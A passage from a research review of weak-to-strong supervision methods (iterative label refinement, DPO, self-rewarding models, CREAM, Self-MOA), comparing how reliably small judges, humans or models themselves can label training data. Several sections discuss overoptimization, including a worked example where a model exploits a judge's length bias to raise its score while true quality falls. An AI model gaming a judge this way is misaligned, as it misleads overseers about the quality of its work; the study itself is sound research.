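The tasks were GSM8K, BIRD (writing database queries in SQL) and SaferPaca, which mixes everyday instructions with unsafe requests that the model should refuse. The models had 2, 7 and 70 billion parameters. In all four combinations Ye and colleagues tried, the larger model did better than the demonstrations it had learned from. In 2023, Burns and colleagues had reported this effect for classification and called it weak-to-strong generalization. But the larger model still did much worse than it did after training on correct answers.

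DPO should have closed some of that gap, but with the small judge it brought little or no improvement. With a perfect judge, which checked answers against the truth, DPO improved the model, even though the model had learned from the same weak demonstrations.

An experiment on GSM8K suggests why. Ye and colleagues varied $\beta$, the strength of DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model, from 0.01 to 10, and tested each setting with the perfect judge, the small judge and an even mixture of the two. With the perfect judge, weaker penalties worked better because the starting model had many errors to unlearn. With the small judge, weak penalties led to overoptimization, and only a narrow range of strong ones gave any improvement. A penalty strong enough to limit the effect of the judge's errors also limited how far the model could move away from the errors it had learned from the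 demonstrations.

### How iterative label refinement works

One round of ILR has six steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two equal halves.
2. Fine-tune one model on each half.
3. Have each model write a new answer to every prompt in the half it hasn't seen.
4. Ask the judge to compare the old and new answers. In the simulations, the judge saw only pairs that clearly differed: a different final number in GSM8K, a different query result in BIRD, or, in SaferPaca, the half of the pairs whose texts were least alike by a numerical measure.
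5. Replace the demonstration wherever the new answer wins, up to 15 per cent of the dataset. If more new answers win, use the ones the judge is most confident about.
6. Fine-tune a new model on the whole revised dataset, starting from the pre-trained base model.

The next round starts from the revised dataset. Ye and colleagues call the third step cross-labelling. It's necessary because a model tends to repeat answers it trained on. If the small model's demonstration for a GSM8K problem adds two numbers it should have multiplied, a model trained on that demonstration may well make the same mistake, leaving the judge no better answer to choose. A model trained on the other half of the data hasn't trained on that demonstration, though it may have learned similar mistakes.

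Retraining from the base model removes mistakes that earlier versions learned from answers no longer in the dataset. Fine-tuning the current model further would suppress them only indirectly. Some mistakes can remain even after retraining, because models trained on the old demonstrations wrote the new answers.

The judge's errors can also do less harm in ILR because it trains the model only by imitation. In Geng and colleagues' experiment with headings, DPO made the model use far more headings than its examples did, but imitation didn't. If a judge wrongly favours headings, ILR fills the dataset with whichever of the model's own answers have more of them. This is a smaller error than DPO can make from the same verdicts, though the bias could still build up over many rounds.

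### When replacement raises accuracy

Suppose 400 of 1,000 demonstrations are correct, and the models answer half of the unseen prompts correctly, whether the old answer was right or wrong. On 300 prompts only the new answer is correct, and on 200 only the old one is. On the other 500, both are correct or both are wrong, so the choice doesn't affect the count. A judge that picks the correct answer 60 per cent of the time replaces 180 of the 300 wrong answers with correct ones and discards 80 of the 200 correct answers, which raises the number of correct demonstrations from 400 to 500.

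With other invented accuracies, and no cap on replacements, the outcome varies:

| Correct demonstrations | Correct new answers | Judge's accuracy | Mistakes repaired | Correct answers lost | Correct demonstrations afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 500 | 60% | 180 | 80 | 500 |
| 400 | 500 | 50% | 150 | 100 | 450 |
| 400 | 500 | 35% | 105 | 130 | 375 |
| 700 | 600 | 55% | 99 | 126 | 673 |
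| 700 | 600 | 70% | 126 | 84 | 742 |

Ye and colleagues write that accuracy will rise as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. The fourth row is a counterexample. There the judge is right 55 per cent of the time, but the demonstrations are already better than the new answers, so it has more chances to do harm than good. If $a$ is the share of correct demonstrations, $b$ the share of correct new answers and $q$ the judge's accuracy, replacement helps when

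$$\frac{q}{1-q}>\frac{a/(1-a)}{b/(1-b)}$$

When the new answers are more accurate than the old ones, the right-hand side is below 1, so even choosing between them at random improves the dataset. The condition becomes harder to meet as the dataset improves. If the judge is right 60 per cent of the time and half of the new answers are correct, replacement can raise the dataset's accuracy to at most 60 per cent unless the models also improve.

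The cap slows these changes. In the first row, the judge would accept about 410 new answers, including 150 that replace one wrong answer with another. Keeping a random 150 of the 410 to meet the cap would add 37 correct demonstrations. Keeping the 150 that the judge accepted most confidently would add about 70, if the judge were right in 80 per cent of those verdicts and they were spread evenly over the kinds of pair.

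Cross-labelling also matters in this example. If a single model were trained on all 1,000 demonstrations and repeated the old answer to 80 per cent of the prompts, only 60 of the 300 possible repairs would remain.

### ILR against DPO in the simulations

ILR did better than DPO in all four settings. Ye and colleagues give the fullest figures for GSM8K with the 2-billion-parameter model supervising the 7-billion-parameter one. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the model solved after each round:

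| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| DPO on cross-labelled answers | 36.2 | 35.6 | 34.6 | 33.4 |
| DPO on demonstrations against new answers | 36.3 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 34.8 |
| Conservative DPO | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| Robust DPO | 35.7 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| ILR | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

ILR leads DPO by 3.8 points at round four, partly because DPO got worse each round. A developer with some reliable test questions would have stopped DPO after the first round. Comparing each method's best round reduces the lead to 2.6 points.

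The third row comes closest to testing the central claim in isolation. Its preference pairs compare demonstrations with new answers, as ILR's judge does, but DPO trains the model on these preferences instead of using them to edit the dataset. The model's performance still declined. The second row rules out another explanation, since giving DPO cross-labelled answers didn't help much either.

Robust DPO ended slightly below ordinary DPO, although it had outperformed ordinary DPO in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments. Its correction assumes that errors are random, but a small model repeats the same kinds of mistake. Robust DPO's stronger updates may then reinforce those mistakes.

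Lack of feedback doesn't explain DPO's failure. In the simulations, the model wrote six answers to each prompt for DPO and the judge compared three pairs of them, whereas ILR needed at most one comparison per prompt. Ye and colleagues then trained DPO on only the 15 per cent of comparisons in which the judge was most confident. Training on all the comparisons gave lower accuracy after one round, 32 per cent rather than 36 per cent.

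*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, 2026) reports a much better result for preference training with a weak judge, using a method that weights each pair by the weak model's confidence. With 20 per cent of the human annotations, this method did better than standard DPO trained on all of them. Ye and colleagues' setting is harsher because the demonstrations are unreliable as well as the comparisons, and selecting confident verdicts wasn't enough to rescue DPO there.

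A better judge helps ILR too. When Ye and colleagues gave it the perfect judge on GSM8K, the accuracy of the demonstrations approached and sometimes exceeded that of a model trained on correct answers. This makes sense because a perfect judge never discards a correct answer, and each round gives the remaining wrong answers another chance to be replaced with correct ones.

The size of the cap made less difference. On GSM8K, Ye and colleagues tried replacing up to 5, 15, 20 and 30 per cent of the dataset per round. At 5 per cent, the demonstrations improved too slowly. The larger caps brought them to a similar accuracy but made training less stable.

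### Replacing answers without a judge

When Ye and colleagues replaced a fixed share of the demonstrations with new answers each round, without a judge comparing them, the model got worse in all four settings. Random replacement would be expected to increase the number of correct answers if the new answers are better than the demonstrations on average. In the example with 400 correct demonstrations, replacing 150 at random would add 15 correct ones.

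Ye and colleagues suggest that the cause may be model collapse, a decline that other researchers have observed in models trained on unfiltered model output. A simpler possibility is that the new answers are little or no better than the demonstrations, because each model that writes them has trained on only half the data. This could happen even where a model trained on the whole dataset writes better answers than the demonstrations. The published results don't show which explanation is correct.

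*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect a limit on how well a model can correct weak labels by itself. In its analysis, a strong model treats the weak answers as evidence about which of several concepts it should apply. The corrected labels can be nearly unbiased if the weak answers clearly rule out the wrong concepts. But if the weak answers have themselves shifted away from the right concept, the corrected labels keep part of the error, however many are collected. In the paper's experiments, training on refined labels worked better than training on weak labels but worse than training on ideal ones.

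*Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* describes a method that has a similar name to ILR but needs little human supervision. It corrects a language model's guesses about which of two classes a text belongs to by comparing two unlabelled collections that contain different proportions of the positive class. Written answers have no such fixed classes, so ILR needs a judgment of which answer in each pair is better.

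### The study with human supervisors

Small models may not make the same mistakes as people, so Ye and colleagues recruited online workers to write demonstrations for 1,000 instructions from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The workers had one to two minutes per answer and could not use outside sources. Other workers had 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. ILR and DPO each trained Llama 3 70B for two rounds, with 1,000 comparisons per round. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers with reference answers.

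One worker, asked to explain a random forest, described a forest that doesn't appear on maps. The model's answer described a machine-learning method that combines decision trees. Another worker preferred the model's answer, and it replaced the human demonstration.

ILR improved the model in both rounds and ended ahead of DPO. DPO improved slowly with a strong penalty. With a weak one, it improved quickly at first and then levelled off, which Ye and colleagues suspect was due to overoptimization. Outdated answers may also have contributed, because the researchers collected DPO's comparisons only on answers from the model trained with $\beta$ at 0.1 and reused them for the other settings. In round two, a model with a weaker penalty therefore learned from pairs that a different model had written.

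ILR achieved its gain with few changes to the demonstrations. Ye and colleagues capped changes at 10 per cent per round, or 100 demonstrations, which worked best of the three caps they tried.

In the second round, workers chose the model's answer over the human one less often. Ye and colleagues suggest that the newer answers may have been harder for hurried workers to judge, or that the model may not have been improving enough to beat the demonstrations consistently. The decline probably didn't limit ILR in these two rounds. In both, workers preferred the model's answer with at least moderate confidence on more than 20 per cent of the questions, about twice what the cap allowed. Over more rounds, though, the supply of accepted replacements could run low.

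The study supports only part of the case for ILR. The results looked most like the simulations with weak demonstrations and reliable comparisons, which suggests that people can still compare everyday answers well in under a minute. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure may not reproduce the errors people make on tasks that are too hard for them, and suggest competition mathematics or programming as a better test. They also tested only DPO, so it is unclear whether RLHF with a separate reward model and PPO would fail in the same way. The two approaches could also be combined, since DPO might work better after several rounds of ILR, when the starting model has fewer errors to unlearn.

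### Letting the model's weaknesses choose what to rewrite

ILR generates an alternative to every demonstration in every round. Another approach is to look for the examples that most need revision. *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for reinforcement learning with limited data, argues that weak supervision shouldn't stay fixed, because its reliability may change as the model changes. One of the methods it covers, TraPO, tracks how the model's tentative answers change during training and keeps those that change in a similar way to its answers on a small set of questions with trusted labels.

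Tang, Gao and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to demonstrations. Their system, Middo (model-informed dynamic data optimization), looks for three kinds of weakness after each round:

- Difficulty: the model's loss on an example is high both before and after training. Middo rewrites the instruction in a simpler form.
- Isolation: the model's internal representation of an example is unlike those of its two nearest neighbours, which suggests that the dataset covers the subject thinly. Middo keeps the example and adds a new one inspired by it and its neighbours.
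- Poor quality: the model gives the example low marks for clarity, completeness and factual accuracy. Middo replaces it with an improved version.

Each threshold is the average of the signal plus a fixed multiple $m$ of its standard deviation. If the average loss is 1.5, the standard deviation is 0.6 and $m$ is 1, an example counts as too difficult when its loss exceeds 2.1. This threshold falls as the model improves and the average loss drops. Middo sets separate thresholds for the losses before and after training. At the end of each round, Middo starts again from the base model and fine-tunes it on the revised dataset, as ILR does.

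In Middo, the model being trained only chooses what to revise, and GPT-4o-mini writes the revisions. The new text therefore isn't generated data in the sense used for ILR, and no judge checks that it is better than the old. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, the original instruction asks for the mode, or most frequent value, of six different numbers, which have no mode. The "easier" version asks which number appears most often in the list 3, 7, 2, 3, 5, 7, where 3 and 7 tie. In an ILR-style comparison, a judge could have rejected this revision.

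Tang and colleagues ran three rounds on three datasets: Alpaca, whose answers came from an older OpenAI model, a version of Alpaca with new answers by GPT-4o-mini, and WizardLM, a set of more complex instructions. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and reasoning:

| Model and dataset | Unrevised | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
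| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 32.5 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca with GPT-4o-mini's answers | 40.8 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WizardLM | 39.0 | 42.8 | 42.3 | 42.0 |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca | 25.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 29.7 |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca with GPT-4o-mini's answers | 34.6 | 34.1 | 35.1 | 32.9 |
| Mistral 7B, WizardLM | 34.9 | 37.4 | 38.2 | 38.6 |

Much of the largest gain, 7.15 points for Llama on Alpaca, came from using a better model to write the answers. Having GPT-4o-mini answer every Alpaca instruction once, without Middo's signals or repeated rounds, gave a score of 40.8, higher than Middo reached in three rounds on the original dataset. Starting from GPT-4o-mini's answers, Middo added at most 2.2 points for Llama and 0.5 for Mistral, and Mistral ended below its starting score.

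There is better evidence that choosing examples carefully has some value. Llama scored 42.6 when trained on only the 8,800 examples that Middo had written for Alpaca, compared with 40.8 when trained on the 52,000 answers that GPT-4o-mini had written without any selection. In a test of the first round on Alpaca, rewriting about 15 per cent of the data worked better than rewriting 5 or 30 per cent.

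Removing any one of Middo's three signals lowered the average score on four benchmarks by 1.9 to 3.1 points in the third round. But removing a signal also reduces the amount of text that GPT-4o-mini contributes. A fairer test would have GPT-4o-mini rewrite the same number of examples, chosen either at random or just once by the first model. Without such a test, we can't tell how much of Middo's gain comes from updating the selection as the model changes.

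The examples added for isolated subjects increased Alpaca from 52,002 to 57,636 examples over the three rounds for Llama, although Tang and colleagues claim that the dataset stays the same size. The number of examples Middo marked as too difficult fell from 1,180 in the first round to 242 in the third, and the number marked as poor fell from 1,159 to 381. When Tang and colleagues continued past the third round on Alpaca, performance dropped sharply.

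## The case for letting the model label its own new pairs each round

Iterative label refinement still needs an outside judge to compare each new answer with the old one. These judgments are expensive, and a round later the model may no longer give the answers that were compared. The last of the five positions avoids most outside judgments by having the current model write new pairs of answers each round and label them itself, so the judge is always as recent as the answers.

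### Self-rewarding language models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. Fine-tuning first teaches one model two skills, following instructions and grading answers. Each round then has three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each new prompt.
2. The same model grades them on a five-point scale, following written criteria. An answer earns one point for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and so on up to a fifth for expert knowledge with nothing superfluous.
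3. The answers with the highest and lowest grades form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs.

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure on Llama 3.1 8B, starting with 5,000 demonstrations and 1,871 examples of graded answers. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 6.0 per cent to 11.0, 15.7, 17.1 and 19.7 per cent over four rounds. The 70-billion-parameter version's win rate rose from 12.8 to 32.9 per cent in its best round.

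The same kind of grading can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. In *Dynamic Alignment for Collective Agency*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2025) had a 20-billion-parameter model score eight of its own answers to each prompt for how well they served a broad value they call collective agency. They then trained the model on those scores with GRPO. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 87 per cent of the comparisons it judged consistently.

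Small models are poor graders. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) found that with models of about 7 billion parameters, training on self-assigned grades lowered performance from the first round. It and other work therefore infer a small model's preferences from the probabilities it gives to its answers.

### How Spread Preference Annotation works

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, use DPO's implied reward as the judge. Their aim is to spread the preferences in a few labelled pairs over many new answers. They started from a version of Mistral 7B that had only had supervised fine-tuning, and took 2,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, or 3.3 per cent of the dataset. They describe these labels as human, although UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4. The method runs as follows:

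1. Train the initial model $\pi_{\text{init}}$ on the labelled pairs with DPO, which gives $\pi_0$.
2. In round $t$, take a new set of prompts and have the latest model, $\pi_{t-1}$, write two answers to each.
3. Calculate how strongly that model prefers the first answer:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

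4. Label the first answer as chosen if $p$ is above one half, and the second otherwise.
5. Train $\pi_{t-1}$ on the new pairs with DPO, softening the labels that the model comes to doubt. The result is $\pi_t$.

The three rounds used 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 prompts.

Suppose that in round three of the bread example the model writes answer C, which recommends freezing, and answer D, which gives the same explanation but recommends the fridge. Their log-probabilities might be:

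| | C (freezer) | D (fridge) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model | −110 | −95 |
| Initial model | −140 | −115 |
| Increase since the start | 30 | 20 |

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (30 − 20), or 1, which gives C a 73 per cent probability of being preferred to D, so the model labels C as chosen. Without the initial model as a reference, it would have labelled D as chosen, because the latest model assigns D a higher probability.

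Kim and colleagues tested the choice of reference model by training the round-one model for one more round with different judges. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 11.9 to 19.6 per cent when the judge used the initial model as the reference, to 17.7 per cent with the previous round's model, and only to 12.4 per cent with no reference. A comparison with the previous round's model probably captures only what the model learned in the latest round, whereas a comparison with the initial model also includes what it learned from the labelled pairs.

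For training, the reference model changes to $\pi_{t-1}$. At the first step, the model and its reference are identical, so the model's preference on every pair is 50 per cent and can't be used to identify doubtful labels. Kim and colleagues therefore leave the labels unchanged for the first fifth of the round. After that, they lower the label from 1 to 0.9 on any pair whose confidence falls in the bottom tenth, compared with the 50 most recent examples.

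Suppose that by then, training on other pairs has raised the log-probability of C by 1 and that of D by 4. The margin is 0.1 × (1 − 4), or −0.3, so the model's confidence in the label is 43 per cent. If that confidence is in the bottom tenth of all pairs, the softer label reduces the push towards C from 0.57 to 0.47. The pair still teaches the model to prefer C, but more weakly. This step can't reverse a label, and it leaves about nine in ten labels unchanged.

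### A detector that is meant to be independent

A model's doubts about a label are weak evidence if nearly the same model assigned it. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate the confidence of a model further along in training, by a step they call decoupled noise detection. For every next token, they take the logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities) and extrapolate from the reference model through the current one:

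$$\tilde h=h_\theta+\lambda\,(h_\theta-h_{\text{ref}})$$

The three rounds use $\lambda$ values of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, in that order. The extrapolated model approximates one trained with the divergence penalty divided by $1+\lambda$. DPO already computes both sets of logits, so the estimate adds almost no computation.

How independent this detector is can be worked out from the formula. If $m$ is the current model's margin on a pair, the extrapolated margin is

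$$\tilde m=(1+\lambda)\,m-\beta\,(Z_w-Z_l)$$

where $Z_w$ and $Z_l$ correct for the fact that the extrapolated probabilities must again sum to one at each token of the chosen and rejected answers. Without these corrections, every margin would grow by the same factor and the same pairs would make up the bottom tenth. In the example, −0.3 would become −0.34.

The corrections are largest at tokens where the current round has changed the model's predictions most. A pair therefore looks more doubtful when its chosen answer contains more of these recent changes than its rejected answer. This signal differs from the model's confidence, but it still comes entirely from the model and its recent versions.

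### What the self-labelled pairs achieved

The win rates are again on AlpacaEval 2, with and without the correction for length:

| Training | Length-corrected win rate | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 7.6 | 4.7 | 6.34 |
| DPO on the 2,000 labelled pairs | 9.0 | 7.7 | 6.81 |
| DPO on all of UltraFeedback | 11.8 | 10.0 | 6.87 |
| New pairs each round, labelled by PairRM | 11.9 | 9.5 | 6.98 |
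| Spread Preference Annotation | 15.4 | 21.1 | 6.94 |

PairRM, a separate reward model, was trained on about 500,000 comparisons, but using it as the judge led to worse results on AlpacaEval than letting the model label its own pairs. Kim and colleagues suggest that this happened because PairRM stayed fixed while the model's answers became less like PairRM's training data. The two judges led to similar results in the first round and different results in the second, which fits this explanation.

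Some of the raw gain comes from longer answers. The average answer grew from 901 characters after supervised fine-tuning to 2,749 after the second round. The third round raised the raw win rate from 19.9 to 21.1 per cent but lowered the length-corrected rate from 16.2 to 15.4. With Llama 3 8B, the method led DPO trained on the labelled pairs by 9.5 points in raw win rate but by only 0.9 after correcting for length. On MT-Bench, Mistral improved in most subjects but got worse at mathematics.

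The ablation of the softening step gave these results:

| Version | Length-corrected win rate | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No softening | 14.4 | 19.9 | 6.86 |
| Softening, based on the current model's confidence | 14.7 | 19.9 | 7.09 |
| Softening, based on the extrapolated model's confidence | 15.4 | 21.1 | 6.94 |

The new pairs account for about 12 of the 13.5 points gained in raw win rate over DPO on the labelled pairs, and refinement for little more than one. Using the model's own confidence hardly changed either win rate, so most of refinement's gain on AlpacaEval came from the extrapolation. On MT-Bench, however, the version with extrapolation scored lower than the simpler one. When Kim and colleagues drew three different sets of 2,000 labelled pairs, the length-corrected win rate after two rounds ranged from 13.8 to 16.4, a wider spread than in the ablation. The raw win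 rate varied by only 0.3 points, so its gain is harder to dismiss as an effect of which pairs were drawn.

Outside labels were still valuable. After two rounds, the raw win rate was 11.3 per cent when the method started from 0.8 per cent of UltraFeedback's labels, and 23.8 per cent when it started from 10 per cent. Kim and colleagues also tried the method with no labelled pairs, inferring preferences from the difference between Mistral's chat model and its base model. The chat model's win rate rose from 6.3 to 9.8 per cent.

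### When judge and pupil share a mistake

The main objection, which defenders of static datasets raise, is that a model that has learned that a fridge keeps bread fresh may label D as better than C and so reinforce its mistake. Iterative data smoothing carries a similar risk, but it at least starts from an outside judge's verdict on every pair.

CREAM includes a proof that a self-labelling loop converges. The labelling step chooses whichever label gives the current model the lower loss, and the training step then reduces the loss further, so the loss can never rise. This shows only that the model comes to agree with its own labels, which could happen even if those labels were consistently wrong.

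Wang and colleagues measured the danger on two models, using five benchmarks of science questions, common sense and school mathematics. The figures are average accuracies:

| Judge | Llama 3 after round 1 | Llama 3 after round 2 | Llama 2 after round 1 | Llama 2 after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 81.0 | 80.7 | 48.0 | 40.1 |
| The model itself, with CREAM's check | 81.7 | 83.4 | 48.8 | 50.5 |
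| Outside reward model | 83.1 | 82.1 | 58.9 | 59.4 |

Llama 3 started at 80.2 and Llama 2 at 49.4. Plain self-labelling thus did little for the stronger model and lowered the weaker one's score by more than nine points. The outside reward model also used the benchmarks' training answers, so it is more an upper limit than a realistic alternative.

CREAM's reply to the objection is to compare the current model's judgments with those of the model from the round before. If two answers are about equally good, small changes in training should easily change their order, so disagreement between rounds suggests that the label is unreliable. Each round has four steps:

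1. The model writes five answers to each prompt.
2. The current model and the previous one each rank them by implied reward, with the initial model as the reference.
3. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, compares the two orders. Five answers form ten pairs. If the models agree on eight and disagree on two, tau is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6.
4. The consistency rate $C$ is $(\tau+1)/2$, averaged over all prompts. DPO then trains the model on the top- and bottom-ranked answers with a soft label of $C$. If tau were 0.6 throughout, the label would be 0.8.

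Because step 4 averages over all prompts, every pair in a round gets the same soft label. CREAM is therefore conservative DPO with a noise rate that is measured instead of chosen by a researcher. It doesn't identify which labels are doubtful, even though the argument for it is about individual pairs. Wang and colleagues also tried fixed values in place of the measured rate. The best fixed value ended 2.1 points lower on Llama 3 and 0.6 points lower on Llama 2.

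Under plain self-labelling, successive versions of Llama 3 had consistency rates of only 0.39 and 0.46, so they disagreed on more pairs than they agreed on. With CREAM, the rates were 0.73 and 0.92. The increase may mean that the labels became more reliable, but soft labels also slow down training, and a model that has barely changed will agree with its predecessor whether or not both are right.

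In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used the outside reward model instead of the earlier model for the consistency check alone, while the current model still assigned the labels. After one round, Llama 2's average was 50.2 with this independent check, compared with 48.8 with the earlier model, but Llama 3's hardly changed. An earlier version of a model seems to be an adequate check only when the model already judges pairs fairly well.

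### Comparing the present model with its past and future

Self-labelling can also fail when the labels are correct. As the model improves, its worst answers improve along with its best ones. Wang and colleagues, a different team from CREAM's, used GPT-4o-mini to score both answers in each pair from the self-rewarding runs on Llama 3.1 8B. The gap between the two scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size. DPO's gradient depends on the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. The team proves that this difference disappears as the model's internal representations of the two answers converge, provided the gradients vary smoothly with those representations.

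Their method, Temporal Self-Rewarding, takes the two answers from different stages of training:

1. The current model and the initial one each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model grades all fourteen.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The lowest-graded of the fourteen, often an old one, becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers.
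4. If the current model grades one of them above the chosen answer, it takes that answer's place.
5. DPO trains the current model on the improved pairs, and the temporary model has served its purpose.

Two rounds of this take about as much computation as four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. They reached a win rate of 29.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, against 19.7 for the ordinary method, and a length-corrected rate of 27.9, against 19.9. Most of the gain comes from the old answers. Using only those answers, without the future model, four rounds reached 29.1 per cent, or 25.7 after the length correction. On the 70-billion-parameter model the advantage was much smaller, 33.7 per cent against 32.9.

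This result qualifies the claim that new answers should replace old ones. An answer worse than those the model now writes can still be useful as the rejected answer in a pair, as the delta learning hypothesis would predict. In the bread example, C would be paired with answer B from round one, which says only that bread goes stale because it is old.

The contrast with B doesn't solve the problem of shared errors, however. If the model grades D above C, D becomes the chosen answer, and its comparison with B makes the model more likely to give the advice about fridges. When the team handed the grading to Auto-J, a separate judge model, the 6-billion-parameter version did about as well as self-grading and the 13-billion-parameter version did clearly better. This result and the one with PairRM seem to conflict, but both are consistent with the view that an outside judge helps only if it is good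 at judging the answers the model now gives.

### Renewed data with weak outside judges

A compromise is to renew the pairs continually but leave the scoring to automatic classifiers. Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, tested this on four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They first removed the models' existing safety training by fine-tuning them on 15,582 harmful questions and answers. Their method, Self-MOA, then ran for 15 cycles:

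1. Two helper models rewrite up to 1,000 unsafe prompts, creating new variants and disguising their purpose.
2. The model being trained writes several answers to each. Llama Guard 3 scores their safety and UltraLM 13B their helpfulness.
3. A prompt stays only if the standard deviation of its answers' safety or helpfulness scores exceeds 0.01.
4. The method pairs the most helpful answer with the least helpful, the second most helpful with the second least, and so on. It keeps a pair if the first answer leads by more than 0.1 on either score.
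5. Once it has 1,000 pairs, the model trains on them. The set then starts again from empty.

The second threshold does nearly all the filtering. Any two answers that differ by more than 0.1 also push the standard deviation above 0.01, unless the model writes 50 or more answers to a prompt.

The more helpful answer is always the chosen one, even if it is less safe. Safety enters through a variant of DPO for several objectives, whose loss on a pair is, as printed,

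$$-\log\sigma\big(m-\beta w\,\Delta s\big)$$

where $\Delta s$ is how much safer the chosen answer is and $w$, the weight on safety, is 0.99. The original variant also divides everything inside the brackets by the weight on helpfulness, here 0.01. Saha and colleagues dropped this division because it made the gradients too large.

Suppose the chosen answer is less safe by 0.8, $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has just begun. The push towards the unsafe answer is about 0.04 with the division and 0.48 without it, which is almost the same as in ordinary DPO. The printed loss therefore protects safety only if the more helpful answers were usually also the safer ones.

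On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, automatic evaluators scored the models 41.2 per cent better for safety than before training and 9.4 per cent worse for helpfulness. Saha and colleagues also trained a version of each model on a static, human-labelled dataset of about 70,000 pairs. Self-MOA's models were 17.1 per cent safer than these versions and 6.75 per cent less helpful on the same prompts, with 6 to 11 times less training data.

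Human ratings support the comparison less clearly. For each model, annotators rated answers to 30 prompts, with one annotator per answer:

| Average safety rating | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.10 | 2.97 | 2.43 | 2.77 |
| Static human-labelled data | 2.13 | 3.67 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Self-MOA | 3.20 | 3.30 | 3.83 | 3.67 |

The static dataset did better on two of the four models. Self-MOA's average lead of 7.9 per cent comes entirely from Gemma 2, on which the static data had almost no effect. Without that model, the averages are 3.60 for Self-MOA and 3.61 for the static data.

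## Whether quality can be measured while the model changes

When automatic and human ratings disagree after training, as they did over Self-MOA, people can investigate. But during training, a wrong estimate of quality becomes a target, and the next model learns from it before anyone notices. Every method of revising targets relies on such estimates, so the case for revision depends partly on whether estimates that are accurate for the first round's answers are still accurate for the third round's.

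### Five ways to estimate quality

Checking a model's answer against a known one takes little computation, and the correct answer stays the same as the model changes. The method works only where a known answer exists, so it can't check an explanation of why bread goes stale. A typical example is Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final result of a mathematical answer and compares it with the correct one. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 1,098 answers, half of them correct. Of the 360 answers the program accepted, 96 per cent were correct, but it recognised only 63 per cent of the correct answers, because many had an unusual format. If the model's formatting changes during training, the program may therefore reject correct work or reward a model that has only learned the expected layout.

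A reward model can score almost any answer with a single pass through a network, including text unlike anything in its training data, but with no sign that such scores are less reliable. Hong and colleagues tested five public reward models on mathematical answers without showing them the correct results. The models' accuracy was between 47 and 53 per cent, no better than guessing. Hong and colleagues' own reward model, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was shown the correct results, reached 89 per cent.

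Language model judges can follow written criteria, but they need more computation because they usually generate text for each verdict. According to Song, they commonly favour longer answers, the answer that comes first, and answers from their own model family. Developers can correct for length, swap the order of the answers, use a judge from another family or pool several judges. Even so, a general-purpose judge may do worse than a specialised reward model. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B on its own answers with three different judges. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 25.0 per cent with the reward model PairRM, 22.5 with Mistral judging itself and 19.6 with Mixtral, a larger language model.

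Scoring answers by the trained model's own likelihoods takes almost no extra compute, and the scores are always as recent as the answers. But they can't be used to detect a false belief that the model holds, and the scoring standard changes as the model is trained, so equal scores in rounds one and three don't necessarily mean equal quality.

Human comparisons are expensive and soon out of date. Song notes that people often disagree about complex reasoning and code, which limits what a reward model can learn from their judgments. The problem is likely to grow as the model's mistakes become harder to spot. Ye and colleagues suspected this was already happening in their second round.

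### Two readings of a rising score

When the average score rises during training, the answers may have improved, or the model may have learned to exploit the judge's errors. The score alone doesn't show which happened.

Suppose that a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus 0.01 for every word. The model can give answer C, which explains how starch makes bread go stale, or a new answer E, which repeats the same advice and adds an irrelevant history of baking:

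| | Words | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer C | 40 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Answer E | 100 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the true qualities give C a 60 per cent chance of beating E, but this judge's scores give E a 55 per cent chance of beating C. If the higher score decides the label, the label wrongly favours E. Training then moves the model from C to E, which raises the average score from 3.4 to 3.6 but lowers true quality from 3.0 to 2.6.

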